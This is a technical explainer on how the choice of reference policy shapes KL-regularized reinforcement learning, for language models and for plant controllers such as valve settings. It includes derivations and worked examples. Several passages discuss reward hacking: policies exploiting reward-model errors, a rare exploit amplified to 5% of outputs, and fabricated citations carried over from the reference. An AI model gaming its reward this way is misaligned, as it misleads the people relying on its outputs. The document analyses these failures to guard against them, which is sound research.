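# Choosing the reference policy for regularization in language models and plant controllers

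## How a reference policy shapes the policy trained against it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers use it to turn text predictors into assistants, and they have begun to use it for industrial plants, where the system sets valves, feeds and temperatures. In both settings, they often restrain the system by lowering its score whenever its behaviour departs from that of a reference policy. For a chatbot, the reference might be an earlier checkpoint of the same model. For a chemical reactor, it might be the existing control program or the habits of the people who ran the reactor by hand.

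A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens (the word fragments it produces one at a time) or, more coarsely, whole responses to a prompt. A plant controller is a policy whose actions are settings. Training raises a number called the reward, which is rarely what people actually want. It is usually a measurable stand-in, called a proxy reward. For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. Such a network is always a proxy for the underlying preferences, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), and a language model can learn to exploit its errors. A plant's reward might be an hourly profit figure that leaves out wear on a pump.

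Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists ways that models fail when optimized hard against a proxy reward, such as repeating themselves, switching languages, or following readable mathematical reasoning to an extremely wrong answer. Korbak and colleagues describe a problem that would remain even with a perfect reward. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, so the model loses variety and, in practice, often fluency.

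A restraint needs some measure of distance between policies, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) ),

with the sum running over all actions a and the logarithm natural. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order, which is why it is not a true distance. The trained policy normally goes first, and that makes the penalty lopsided. Suppose a policy abandons an action that the reference takes half the time, and spreads the freed probability evenly over the rest. The divergence is log 2, about 0.7. If the policy instead adopts, as its only action, something the reference does one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, about 4.6. New habits cost far more than lost ones.

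### The objective and its optimum

With those pieces the training objective is short:

expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

The penalty strength β sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset one unit of divergence. At β = 0 only the reward counts, and as β grows without limit the best policy approaches the reference. The first team to train language models this way adjusted β to hold divergence at a target, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, while current recipes mostly use a small fixed β or no penalty.

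The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and the derivation takes a few lines. Write π(a) for the policy's probability of action a, ref(a) for the reference's, and r(a) for the reward. The objective is then

Σ π(a) · [ r(a) − β · log( π(a) / ref(a) ) ].

Since r(a) equals β · log exp(r(a)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / [ ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) ] ).

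This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in square brackets do not sum to one. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(a) = ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

The objective now equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. This is what "the regularized policy" means in the ideal case. Each action's probability under π* is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

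Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence that updates it, and the regularized policy is the posterior. Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that the formula follows from the objective, not the training algorithm. A lab that switches algorithms but keeps the objective therefore still aims at the same target policy.

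*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for whole multi-step trajectories. For a plant controller, which acts step by step under some randomness, the usual approach is to subtract the penalty at every time step. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) sets out this approach in general form. Under this approach, the reward in the formula becomes the expected long-run return from an action, minus future penalties.

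### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a vague one (A), a correct one (B), and a correct one that includes a check of the answer (C). The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Result at β = 1 | Result at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
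| B | 0.39 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

At β = 1, the best response, C, is still rare because its probability has only risen from 1% to about 4%. Average reward rises from 0.41 to about 0.70, and subtracting the divergence penalty of about 0.15 leaves a net score of about 0.55. A policy that always gave response C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a divergence penalty of 4.6, for a net score of −2.6, compared with 0.41 for the reference policy.

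Keeping C down to 4% of responses is harmful if C is excellent, but helpful if C is nonsense that happens to fool the reward model. The formula doesn't distinguish a rare action that is excellent from one that exploits the proxy, so the reference suppresses both through the same mechanism and by the same amount. Lowering β makes C more common in either case, and at β = 0.25 it becomes the most common response.

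It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the penalty itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an experiment in which explicit KL penalties produced more proxy reward at a given distance from the reference policy but no more true reward, so stopping an unpenalized run at the same distance did about as well. If that holds generally, the protection comes from staying near the reference, and the penalty is one way to do that.

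### Two rules of inheritance

Divide the formula for one action by the formula for another and Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ ref(a) / ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

Two rules follow, and most of the argument over which reference to choose comes back to them.

By the first rule, an action with zero reference probability can never appear, because zero times any factor is zero, however large the reward. The penalty has the same effect, since the divergence becomes infinite if the policy gives such an action any probability. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which uses the same objective to model how people and animals plan, explicitly requires the policy to be zero wherever the default policy is zero.

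This rule doesn't strictly apply to language models, because the final step of their computation gives every token some positive probability, so no permitted response is impossible. In practice, though, responses that are rare under the reference are still hard to learn. For a response with a reference probability of one in a billion to become as likely as one that the reference gives nearly always, its reward must be higher by β times 20.7. The policy must also sample the response during training before the response can be rewarded.

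*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the untrained model also reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Across six model comparisons, questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of its successes. One trained model solved 48 questions that it could not solve before training and lost the ability to solve 175 others, even though its developers had periodically renewed the reference during training. Because the study compares complete training recipes, it cannot isolate the effect of the penalty. Its results are consistent with the view that training reweights existing answers, making those already within reach much more reliable and adding few new ones.

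The second rule is that two actions with equal reward keep the same odds relative to each other as they had under the reference. The exponential factor is 1 for any β, so weakening the penalty doesn't change those odds.

The regularized policy can inherit flaws in the reference that the reward does not penalize. Suppose the reward for a factual question depends only on whether the final answer is right, and three in four of the reference's correct answers cite a source that does not exist. Three in four of the regularized policy's correct answers will too. Such answers may well become more common overall. If training raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 80%, the share of all responses that are correct but cite a nonexistent source rises from 30% to 60%.

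GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from the same ratio that the optimum itself has almost no variety at common settings, whereas Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving variety. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and where rewards are equal, the response most likely under the reference stays the most likely. Both groups are right about the formula, but they disagree about which β people use. GX-Chen and colleagues propose leaving β alone and adding a reward bonus to good responses that the reference makes rare. If the reference favours one response by three to one, the rarer response needs an extra β · log 3, or about 1.1β, to become equally likely. For the fabricated citations, this would reduce the share from three in four to one in two. Reducing it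 further requires a reward that is lower for fabricated citations.

Both rules describe the optimum, but a training run can miss it, commonly by producing a policy that is too concentrated. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, confirm that the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's probability ratio between two equally correct answers, but note that methods that learn from their own samples tend in practice to settle on a narrower set. Training can therefore strengthen a preference inherited from the reference policy.

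The penalty can also fail because of how it is coded. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one natural way of writing it into the training loss produces an average update of exactly zero, so the reference has no effect. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, uses an approximation that holds only near the reference. When the policy gives a response 100 times its reference probability, the correct pull back toward the reference is proportional to log 100, or 4.6, but GRPO's version supplies 0.99. A published β may therefore overstate how tightly the reference constrained the policy.

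### A valve position

The same formula works for continuous actions, such as setting a valve's position in percent. Suppose the reference is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on 60, the best position is 70, the reward is −0.1 times the squared distance from 70, and β = 1.

Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a negative squared distance gives another bell curve. Its centre is a weighted average of 60 and 70. The weight on 60 is one over the square of the reference's standard deviation, and the reward sets the weight on 70 at 0.2. If the reference's standard deviation is 2, the weight on 60 is 0.25 and the regularized policy centres on 64.4. If it is 5, the weight on 60 falls to 0.04 and the centre moves to 68.3.

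A consistent reference constrains the trained policy more than an erratic one. Moving the policy's mean from 60 to 70 without changing its width gains 10 units of reward with either reference. The divergence is the squared shift divided by twice the squared standard deviation, which is 12.5 for the consistent reference and 2 for the erratic one. The move is therefore worth making only with the erratic reference, where the reward gained exceeds the divergence.

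None of this depends on whether the reference is right. Both references are centred ten points off the best position. The narrow one might record a crew that consistently followed an outdated instruction, and regularization then affects the policy as if that consistency were evidence for the instruction. Spread in the records can also have causes unrelated to skill, such as a sticky valve or two crews with different habits, and the calculation is the same whatever the cause.

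As the reference's standard deviation approaches zero, the KL divergence goes to infinity. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) identifies this as a practical failure in training against a reference fitted to expert behaviour. Many conventional controllers compute one exact setting for each situation, so their standard deviation is zero, and any departure from such a controller would incur an infinite KL penalty. Engineers then have to give the reference an artificial, nonzero standard deviation or choose another measure of distance.

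### Starting point, reference and source of data

Discussions of the reference often conflate three roles that one policy may or may not fill at once. A policy can be the starting point, which supplies the initial weights; the reference, which appears in the penalty; or the source of the training data.

In the common recipe for assistants, training starts from a copy of the supervised checkpoint (a model that developers have fine-tuned on example responses) and penalizes the policy for moving away from that checkpoint. At each step, the current policy generates new responses, and the reward is applied to those. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the preferred and rejected samples used to train the reward model need not come from the reference, although samples from a nearby model make the learned reward more reliable in the region where training will use it.

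The first two jobs can also go to different models. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested this for DPO, a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A stronger reference model improved the result, but only when it was compatible with the model being trained. The study leaves open what makes two models compatible.

The third job matters most in plants. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) explains that running a half-trained controller on a real production plant is too unsafe and costly. Engineers without a good simulator therefore turn to offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded data. That data comes from whoever or whatever ran the plant, and Wu, Tucker and Nachum's framework uses the policy that produced it as the reference.

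Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, working on industrial control at Siemens, use a different source for each of the starting point, the data and the reference. Their new policy starts from random weights, the data are logs, and the reference is a separate network that imitates the logged actions. Their penalty is the squared distance between actions, which avoids the infinite penalty. Other designs have no reference policy. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, penalize a controller for leaving the region of states and actions covered by past start-ups, whether operators or existing control systems ran them. Inside that region, the penalty does not favour actions that were more common in the past. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a bioreactor project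 in which the existing controller supplied the trajectories for a first round of training, and the learned controller then kept adjusting daily on the live process. The existing controller was therefore a source of data and, indirectly, a starting point.

The distinction between the reference and the starting point matters because, of the two, only the reference affects the policy that unlimited training would reach. Real runs stop early, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that a policy usually ends up close to where it started even without a penalty. This is relevant to the many recent recipes that omit the penalty. Lambert reports that the developers of the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models dropped the KL penalty. The team behind TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward, and they also chose to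 use no penalty (β = 0).

Even when training includes no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the starting model seems to have some of the same effects as a reference. Wu, Xuan and colleagues applied DAPO, a training method whose designers recommend removing the penalty, to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The model lost more solvable questions than it gained on four of six benchmarks. Supervised training from the same starting model, on the same dataset, produced no net loss on any of the six.

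### Four properties of a reference

Competence is how well the reference performs the task by the standard people care about, rather than by the proxy. It matters because the regularized policy keeps part of the reference's error. In the valve example, when the reference is ten points off target, the regularized policy ends up 5.6 points off if the reference is narrow and 1.7 points off if it is wide. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) attributes conflicting published results on the penalty to differences in competence. The penalty preserves diversity and helps on new problems when the base model is capable, but it holds back learning when the base model is weak.

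Coverage is the range of actions to which the reference gives usable probability. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure it by how often a response drawn from a target policy is at least N times as probable under the target as under the model. The lower that frequency, the better the coverage. If the target always gives response C from the table, which has probability 0.01 under the model, the ratio is 100. The frequency is therefore 1 for every N up to 100 and 0 beyond, and finding C takes on the order of a hundred draws from the model. They prove that good coverage in this sense is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the best one. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. In their experiments, a model's overall fit to the data kept improving during training while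 its coverage sometimes got worse. For the valve, position 70 lies five standard deviations from the centre of the narrow reference and two from that of the wide one.

Familiarity is how well the people who supervise the system know how the reference behaves. It isn't in the formula, but Swazinna and colleagues treat a lack of it as one of the main obstacles to using learned controllers in industry, because operators distrust a policy that behaves unexpectedly, even a good one. Their design gives the operator a dial that makes the controller reproduce the old behaviour when set to zero. The operator can turn it up in small steps and return at once to the last comfortable setting. Familiarity depends on the staff as much as on the policy, so a plant can lose it when senior operators retire.

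Computability is whether the reference's probabilities can be calculated exactly or have to be estimated. For a language model whose weights are available, the calculation is routine. A generated response is run through both the trained model and the reference, and their log-probabilities are subtracted. This is impossible for a model that returns only text. It can also be impossible for preference data, because the policy that generated the responses is not always known, as *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. DPO-type methods are not robust to a wrong guess about that policy. A human operator has no log-probabilities, so the penalty has to use a statistical model that imitates the operator, and that model's errors affect the penalty in the same way as the operator's own habits.

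## The pretrained base model as the reference

A pretrained base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers build assistants by training such a model further. Its main attraction as a reference is coverage. Because its training text includes proofs, forum arguments, manuals and code, it gives usable probability to a very wide range of responses, including good ones that it rarely produces. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 2,048 responses from a base model to some of the hardest questions in a 2024 American mathematics competition and found correct solutions among them, often long ones that went back over earlier steps.

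Anyone with the base model's weights can compute its probabilities exactly, and no annotator has shaped the model. A model trained on demonstrations picks up the demonstrators' preferences in length, tone and layout, and a penalty for diverging from that model also preserves those preferences.

Using a pretrained model as the reference predates chatbots. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) treats a trained sequence model as a "prior policy" and trains a second model to earn reward while staying close to it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI text predictor. They penalized departures from the reference to preserve variety and to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were still valid. On tasks where annotators judged only the style of a passage, they also relied on the penalty to keep the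 text coherent and on topic. They modified the base model before using it as the reference. For the style tasks, they trained it further to predict text from a collection of books, and for all tasks they sharpened its probabilities so that likely tokens became likelier.

A policy regularized toward a weak base model can still become much more accurate. In "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences", the base model summarized 6 of 30 articles accurately on each of two datasets. After fine-tuning, it summarized 26 and 29 accurately, mostly because it now copied whole sentences from the source. One explanation in the paper is that the base model already copied occasionally, those copies were accurate, and training reinforced them. Annotators preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones at least 84% of the time, perhaps because copying is quick to check. Using the base model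 as the reference keeps annotators' habits out of the reference policy, but the trained model can still learn them through the reward.

### The cost of becoming an assistant

A base model continues text, which is often different from answering a question. Given "Why do boats float?", it may write an explanation or four more questions, as if continuing a worksheet. Yue and colleagues observe that base models often produce unformatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no worked examples. A policy that has to behave as an assistant must therefore move away from this reference before it improves at any task.

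Suppose that 1% of the base model's responses to a prompt are recognizable answers. Of the policies that always answer, the one with the smallest divergence from the base model keeps those responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Each remaining response becomes 100 times as likely, so the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit of divergence under natural logarithms). Ziegler and colleagues held one of their style tasks to 6 nats. The assistant format would use 77% of that limit and leave 1.4 nats for quality, which is enough to restrict the policy to the best quarter of the answers. If the reference already answered 95% of the time, the format would use 0.05 nats, and the remainder would be enough to restrict the policy to the best one in about 380 answers.

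This crowding-out happens only when the developer fixes the divergence. With a fixed β, the format adds a separate penalty of 4.6β per response, and the odds between any two answers are the same as if the reference never produced worksheet questions. Ziegler and colleagues set β at 0.03 for one summarization task, and at that value the penalty would be about 0.14 on a reward scale with a standard deviation of 1. A developer could reduce it further by including a few worked examples in the reference's prompt. If that raised the share of answers from 1% to 50%, the format would add 0.7 nats of divergence instead of 4.6.

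The mixed quality of the training text is harder to deal with. A base model gives a popular misconception a probability that reflects how often people repeat it. A reward that checks facts will suppress the misconception, but anything the reward ignores keeps its original odds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, solved hard problems, but its text was difficult to read and mixed languages. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to faults in the base model's reasoning habits, which they think example solutions have to correct before reinforcement learning begins.

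The base model is also an unfamiliar reference for most people who review or supervise language models. They know assistants, but probably few have spent much time with a base model, whose behaviour can change completely with the layout of the prompt. Knowing that a new policy stayed within 10 nats of its base model gives them little idea of how the new policy will behave.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

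For mathematics and programming, many recipes replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer or runs tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The optimum then has a simple form. Let s be the base model's success rate on a prompt. The formula for the regularized policy multiplies the base probability of each success by exp(1/β) and leaves each failure as it was, so the total before rescaling is

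Z = s · exp(1/β) + (1 − s).

The probability of a successful response y is therefore

π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(1/β) / Z = ref(y) / [ s + (1 − s) · exp(−1/β) ].

As β falls to zero, exp(−1/β) vanishes and the probability of a successful response y tends to ref(y)/s. The probability of a failure y is ref(y)/Z, which tends to zero because Z grows without bound. The limit is the distribution one would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every failure.

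Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this distribution the filtered model and shows that it is the closest to the base model of all policies that always succeed. The proof is short. The base probability of any success is s times its filtered probability, so for any policy q that always succeeds,

KL(q ‖ base) = KL(q ‖ filtered) + ln(1/s).

The last term is constant, and the first is zero only when q is the filtered model. At β = 0, a policy that always outputs one memorized correct answer scores as well as one that keeps all the base model's variety. Even a tiny penalty makes the more varied policy score higher.

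Published values of β are hard to compare because the effect of β depends on the base model's success rate, s. By the same algebra, reaching 90% success requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate first, estimating s from a batch of base-model samples, and then calculating β from the two.

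The filtered model would solve on the first attempt every question that the base model can ever solve. In practice, trained models often lose the ability to solve some of those questions, so training must be producing a different model. Dymetman suggests that a network may be unable to represent the filtered model. As β shrinks, success outweighs closeness to the reference, and the easiest way for a network to succeed reliably is to memorize a few answers.

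In a toy example of this mechanism, responses are strings of three tokens from an alphabet of three, and a string is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model produces a correct string about 35% of the time. The policy must choose the third token based only on the second, so it cannot match the third to the first directly. At β = 0.2, training puts 97% of the probability on the three strings that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on one string. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six other correct strings, which the trained policy rarely produces at either setting.

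Dymetman points out that other policies of the same restricted type come much closer to the filtered model, and recommends training objectives that reward covering the filtered model's responses. But in the toy case, the policy that does this best succeeds only about 39% of the time, which loses nearly all the gain in accuracy. Collapse also occurred when the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, because training settled on a one-answer solution before reaching it. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β reduced the problem substantially, which suggests lowering β in stages.

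### Can training exceed the base model?

If the ideal result is a filtered base model, can reinforcement learning add anything new? Most of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained directly from them by reinforcement learning, using the same prompts for both. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per question, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Tests on code and visual problems showed the same pattern, although most of those starting models had already had instruction training. In one of the team's own runs, single-attempt accuracy on the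 training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but that check covered only two problems. Distillation, here supervised training on a stronger model's solutions, raised the score at every number of attempts tested.

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. They had another language model grade the reasoning as well as the answer, and on that measure a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. But luck probably doesn't explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues had read each model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Passing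 a full set of software tests by luck is also very hard, and the base models overtook the trained models there too.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose that 20% of a base model's attempts reason soundly and 90% of those reach the right answer, while 10% of the flawed attempts reach it by accident. Then 26% of all attempts succeed, 18% through sound reasoning and 8% by accident. Keeping only the successes raises the share of sound reasoning from 20% to 69% without adding any solution that the base model lacked. Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO, assuming that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) examines what happens when that advantage is weak. If the base model rarely picks the right step, choosing it at one point may barely improve the final reward,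 and training can reinforce flawed reasoning instead.

Work from 2026 supports both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, but got right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. The paper still concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that the number of lost questions can grow as training continues. On one olympiad benchmark, it rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number of newly solved questions fell from 13 to 5.

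The best evidence that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve comes from models that search for information over several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds. The number it could solve within 64 attempts rose from 77 to 81 out of 100, because it gained five and lost one. On mathematics, which the training left out, it gained three and lost three. This gives a rough idea of how many problems would switch between solved and unsolved without relevant training, so a gain of five is suggestive at best.

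*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search agent, whose best of two attempts beat the original model's best of sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to checkpoints from partway through pretraining and finds gains at 1 and 32 attempts. These improvements are useful, but the numbers of attempts are small, and the untrained model in Wu and colleagues' graph-colouring task caught up only when given far more.

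Since no response is strictly impossible for a base model, the practical issue is whether a training run could have found it.

### The penalty or the starting point

A trained policy might stay near its base model because the penalty holds it there, or because training starts there and never samples a success to reward. Both effects are easy to calculate when rewards are 0 or 1. The table gives the success rate of the ideal regularized policy at three values of β, and the chance that a batch of eight responses contains at least one success. Yue's and Zhai's teams both sampled eight responses per question in training.

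| Base model's success rate | Ideal result at β = 0.2 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 | Chance of a success in 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% | 0.0008% |

At β = 0.2, the penalty is a serious limit on hard questions. At β = 0.05, the setting Lambert gives for the open training codebase open-instruct, a one-in-a-million success could become almost certain despite the penalty. But a run that draws eight responses at a time would almost never produce that success, so sampling is a much tighter limit than the penalty.

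Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that GRPO scores each response against the average of its batch. If all eight responses to a question fail, every response equals the average and the reward produces no update. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tests four training methods, including two that estimate the value of intermediate steps, on a task where the base model never sampled a correct answer. None learned anything, but all four succeeded in a setting where the base model started with a success rate of about 20%.

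Experiments with and without the penalty also point to the starting model. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out when they compared training algorithms, and the trained models still fell behind the base model at large k. Zhai and colleagues kept a penalty toward their starting model and saw a small expansion. But when Yue and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@128 was much lower than without it, though single-attempt accuracy hardly changed. The optimum at that β cannot explain this, because it is practically the filtered model, which loses no questions. Something during training presumably caused the drop, but a single comparison is not enough to identify it.

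If a model is limited by a lack of successes to learn from, supplying a few should help. Cai and colleagues gave each model up to 256 attempts per problem, picked 20 problems near the edge of what it could solve, and trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions to them before running ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than in the starting models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Most of the starting models had already had some instruction or reasoning training, so the size of the gain may not carry over to raw base models. A developer using this method can still keep the base model as the reference, by starting reinforcement learning from the model trained on the worked solutions and penalizing divergence from the original.

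A checkpoint's current accuracy is a poor guide to how good a starting point it is. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 that both started at 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. With the same reward for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Pass@k may be more informative. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it, and a developer can measure the initial pass@k before starting a full run.

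## The supervised checkpoint as the reference

The supervised checkpoint, which is trained on example responses from people or a stronger model, became the usual reference partly because it was already available. Preference training needs a starting model that answers questions, and a frozen copy of that model can serve as the reference with no extra training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as the typical arrangement. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) observes that research has focused on how to formulate the penalty and has mostly taken the reference as given.

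One advantage of the supervised checkpoint is that it already answers in the desired form, so the policy needs almost no divergence from it to behave as an assistant. With a base model as the reference, the policy has to diverge to learn this behavior.

### The argument from reward-model accuracy

Another advantage concerns the reward model. In the standard procedure, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, developers sample pairs of responses from the supervised checkpoint. Annotators pick the better response in each pair, and the reward model learns from their choices. The case for using the checkpoint as the reference then runs as follows:

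1. The responses in the reward model's training data came from the supervised checkpoint.
2. A reward model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data.
3. Optimization moves the policy toward other responses, where the reward model makes larger errors.
4. A penalty for diverging from the checkpoint keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score.

Ackermann and colleagues give good reason to believe that the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the checkpoint, and that collecting more comparisons from the checkpoint would not fix this. A reward model can only approximate human preferences, and even with unlimited data, the best approximation for the checkpoint's responses is generally not the best one for the trained policy's responses.

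In practice, the preference data often does not come from the supervised checkpoint. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which describes a large open model from NVIDIA, states that the reference policy did not generate the preference data. In such cases the argument favours staying close to the models that generated the responses, and it gives no particular reason to choose the supervised checkpoint. The argument also does not apply when a program checks the answers, because there is no reward model to keep accurate.

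Staying close to the reference cannot repair errors that the reward model makes on familiar text either. *CHARM* (2025) finds that popular reward models score some language models' outputs higher than human preferences justify. If the reference writes in a style that the reward model overrates, the outputs of a policy that stays near it will be overrated too.

The last step also has a gap, because KL divergence is an average. Suppose the checkpoint produces a reward-model exploit once in a million responses, and the policy learns to produce it 5% of the time. The divergence is only about 0.5 nats, well within the 6 nats that Ziegler's team allowed on one task. But a training set of 60,000 pairs would probably contain no example of the exploit, so the reward model could not have learned that people dislike it.

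Developers can also update the reward model as the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues weight each original comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the checkpoint to produce its two responses. If each response has become ten times as likely, the comparison counts a hundred times as much. This needs no new labels and outperformed standard reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization on a summarization task and a chatbot task. The method's guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows, so a policy that has moved very far still needs new comparisons. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's latest responses and also reports faster training and better results on a separate test. The supervised checkpoint is still a useful source of data in these methods, but developers have less reason to keep the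 policy close to it.

### How DPO uses the reference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the regularized policy π to express the reward as r(a) = β · log( π(a) / ref(a) ) + β · log Z. It then assumes that annotators choose response w over response l with probability σ( r(w) − r(l) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Subtracting one reward from the other cancels Z, so the loss for a pair in which annotators preferred w is −log σ( β · [ log( π(w) / π(l) ) − log( ref(w) / ref(l) ) ] ). The first logarithm is the policy's margin, which is positive when the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. The second is the reference's margin, and the loss depends on the reference only through this margin.

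The reference's margin is therefore the baseline for each pair, and the loss falls as the policy's margin rises above it, even if the policy's margin is negative. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes DPO stop learning too early where the reference prefers the rejected response. With β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, the policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. Yet the pair's weight in the training update has fallen to 0.12, from 0.5 when the policy equalled the reference. Without the reference, the weight would be 0.73.

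This is arguably the correct behavior under the objective. If annotators choose the preferred response 88% of the time, a margin two nats above the reference's is the optimum at β = 1. The policy has kept part of the reference's preference, as the ratio formula implies it should. How soon the weight falls also depends on β. At β = 0.01, which Yuan and colleagues used in their controlled comparison, the policy's margin must rise by 200 nats before the weight falls to 0.12.

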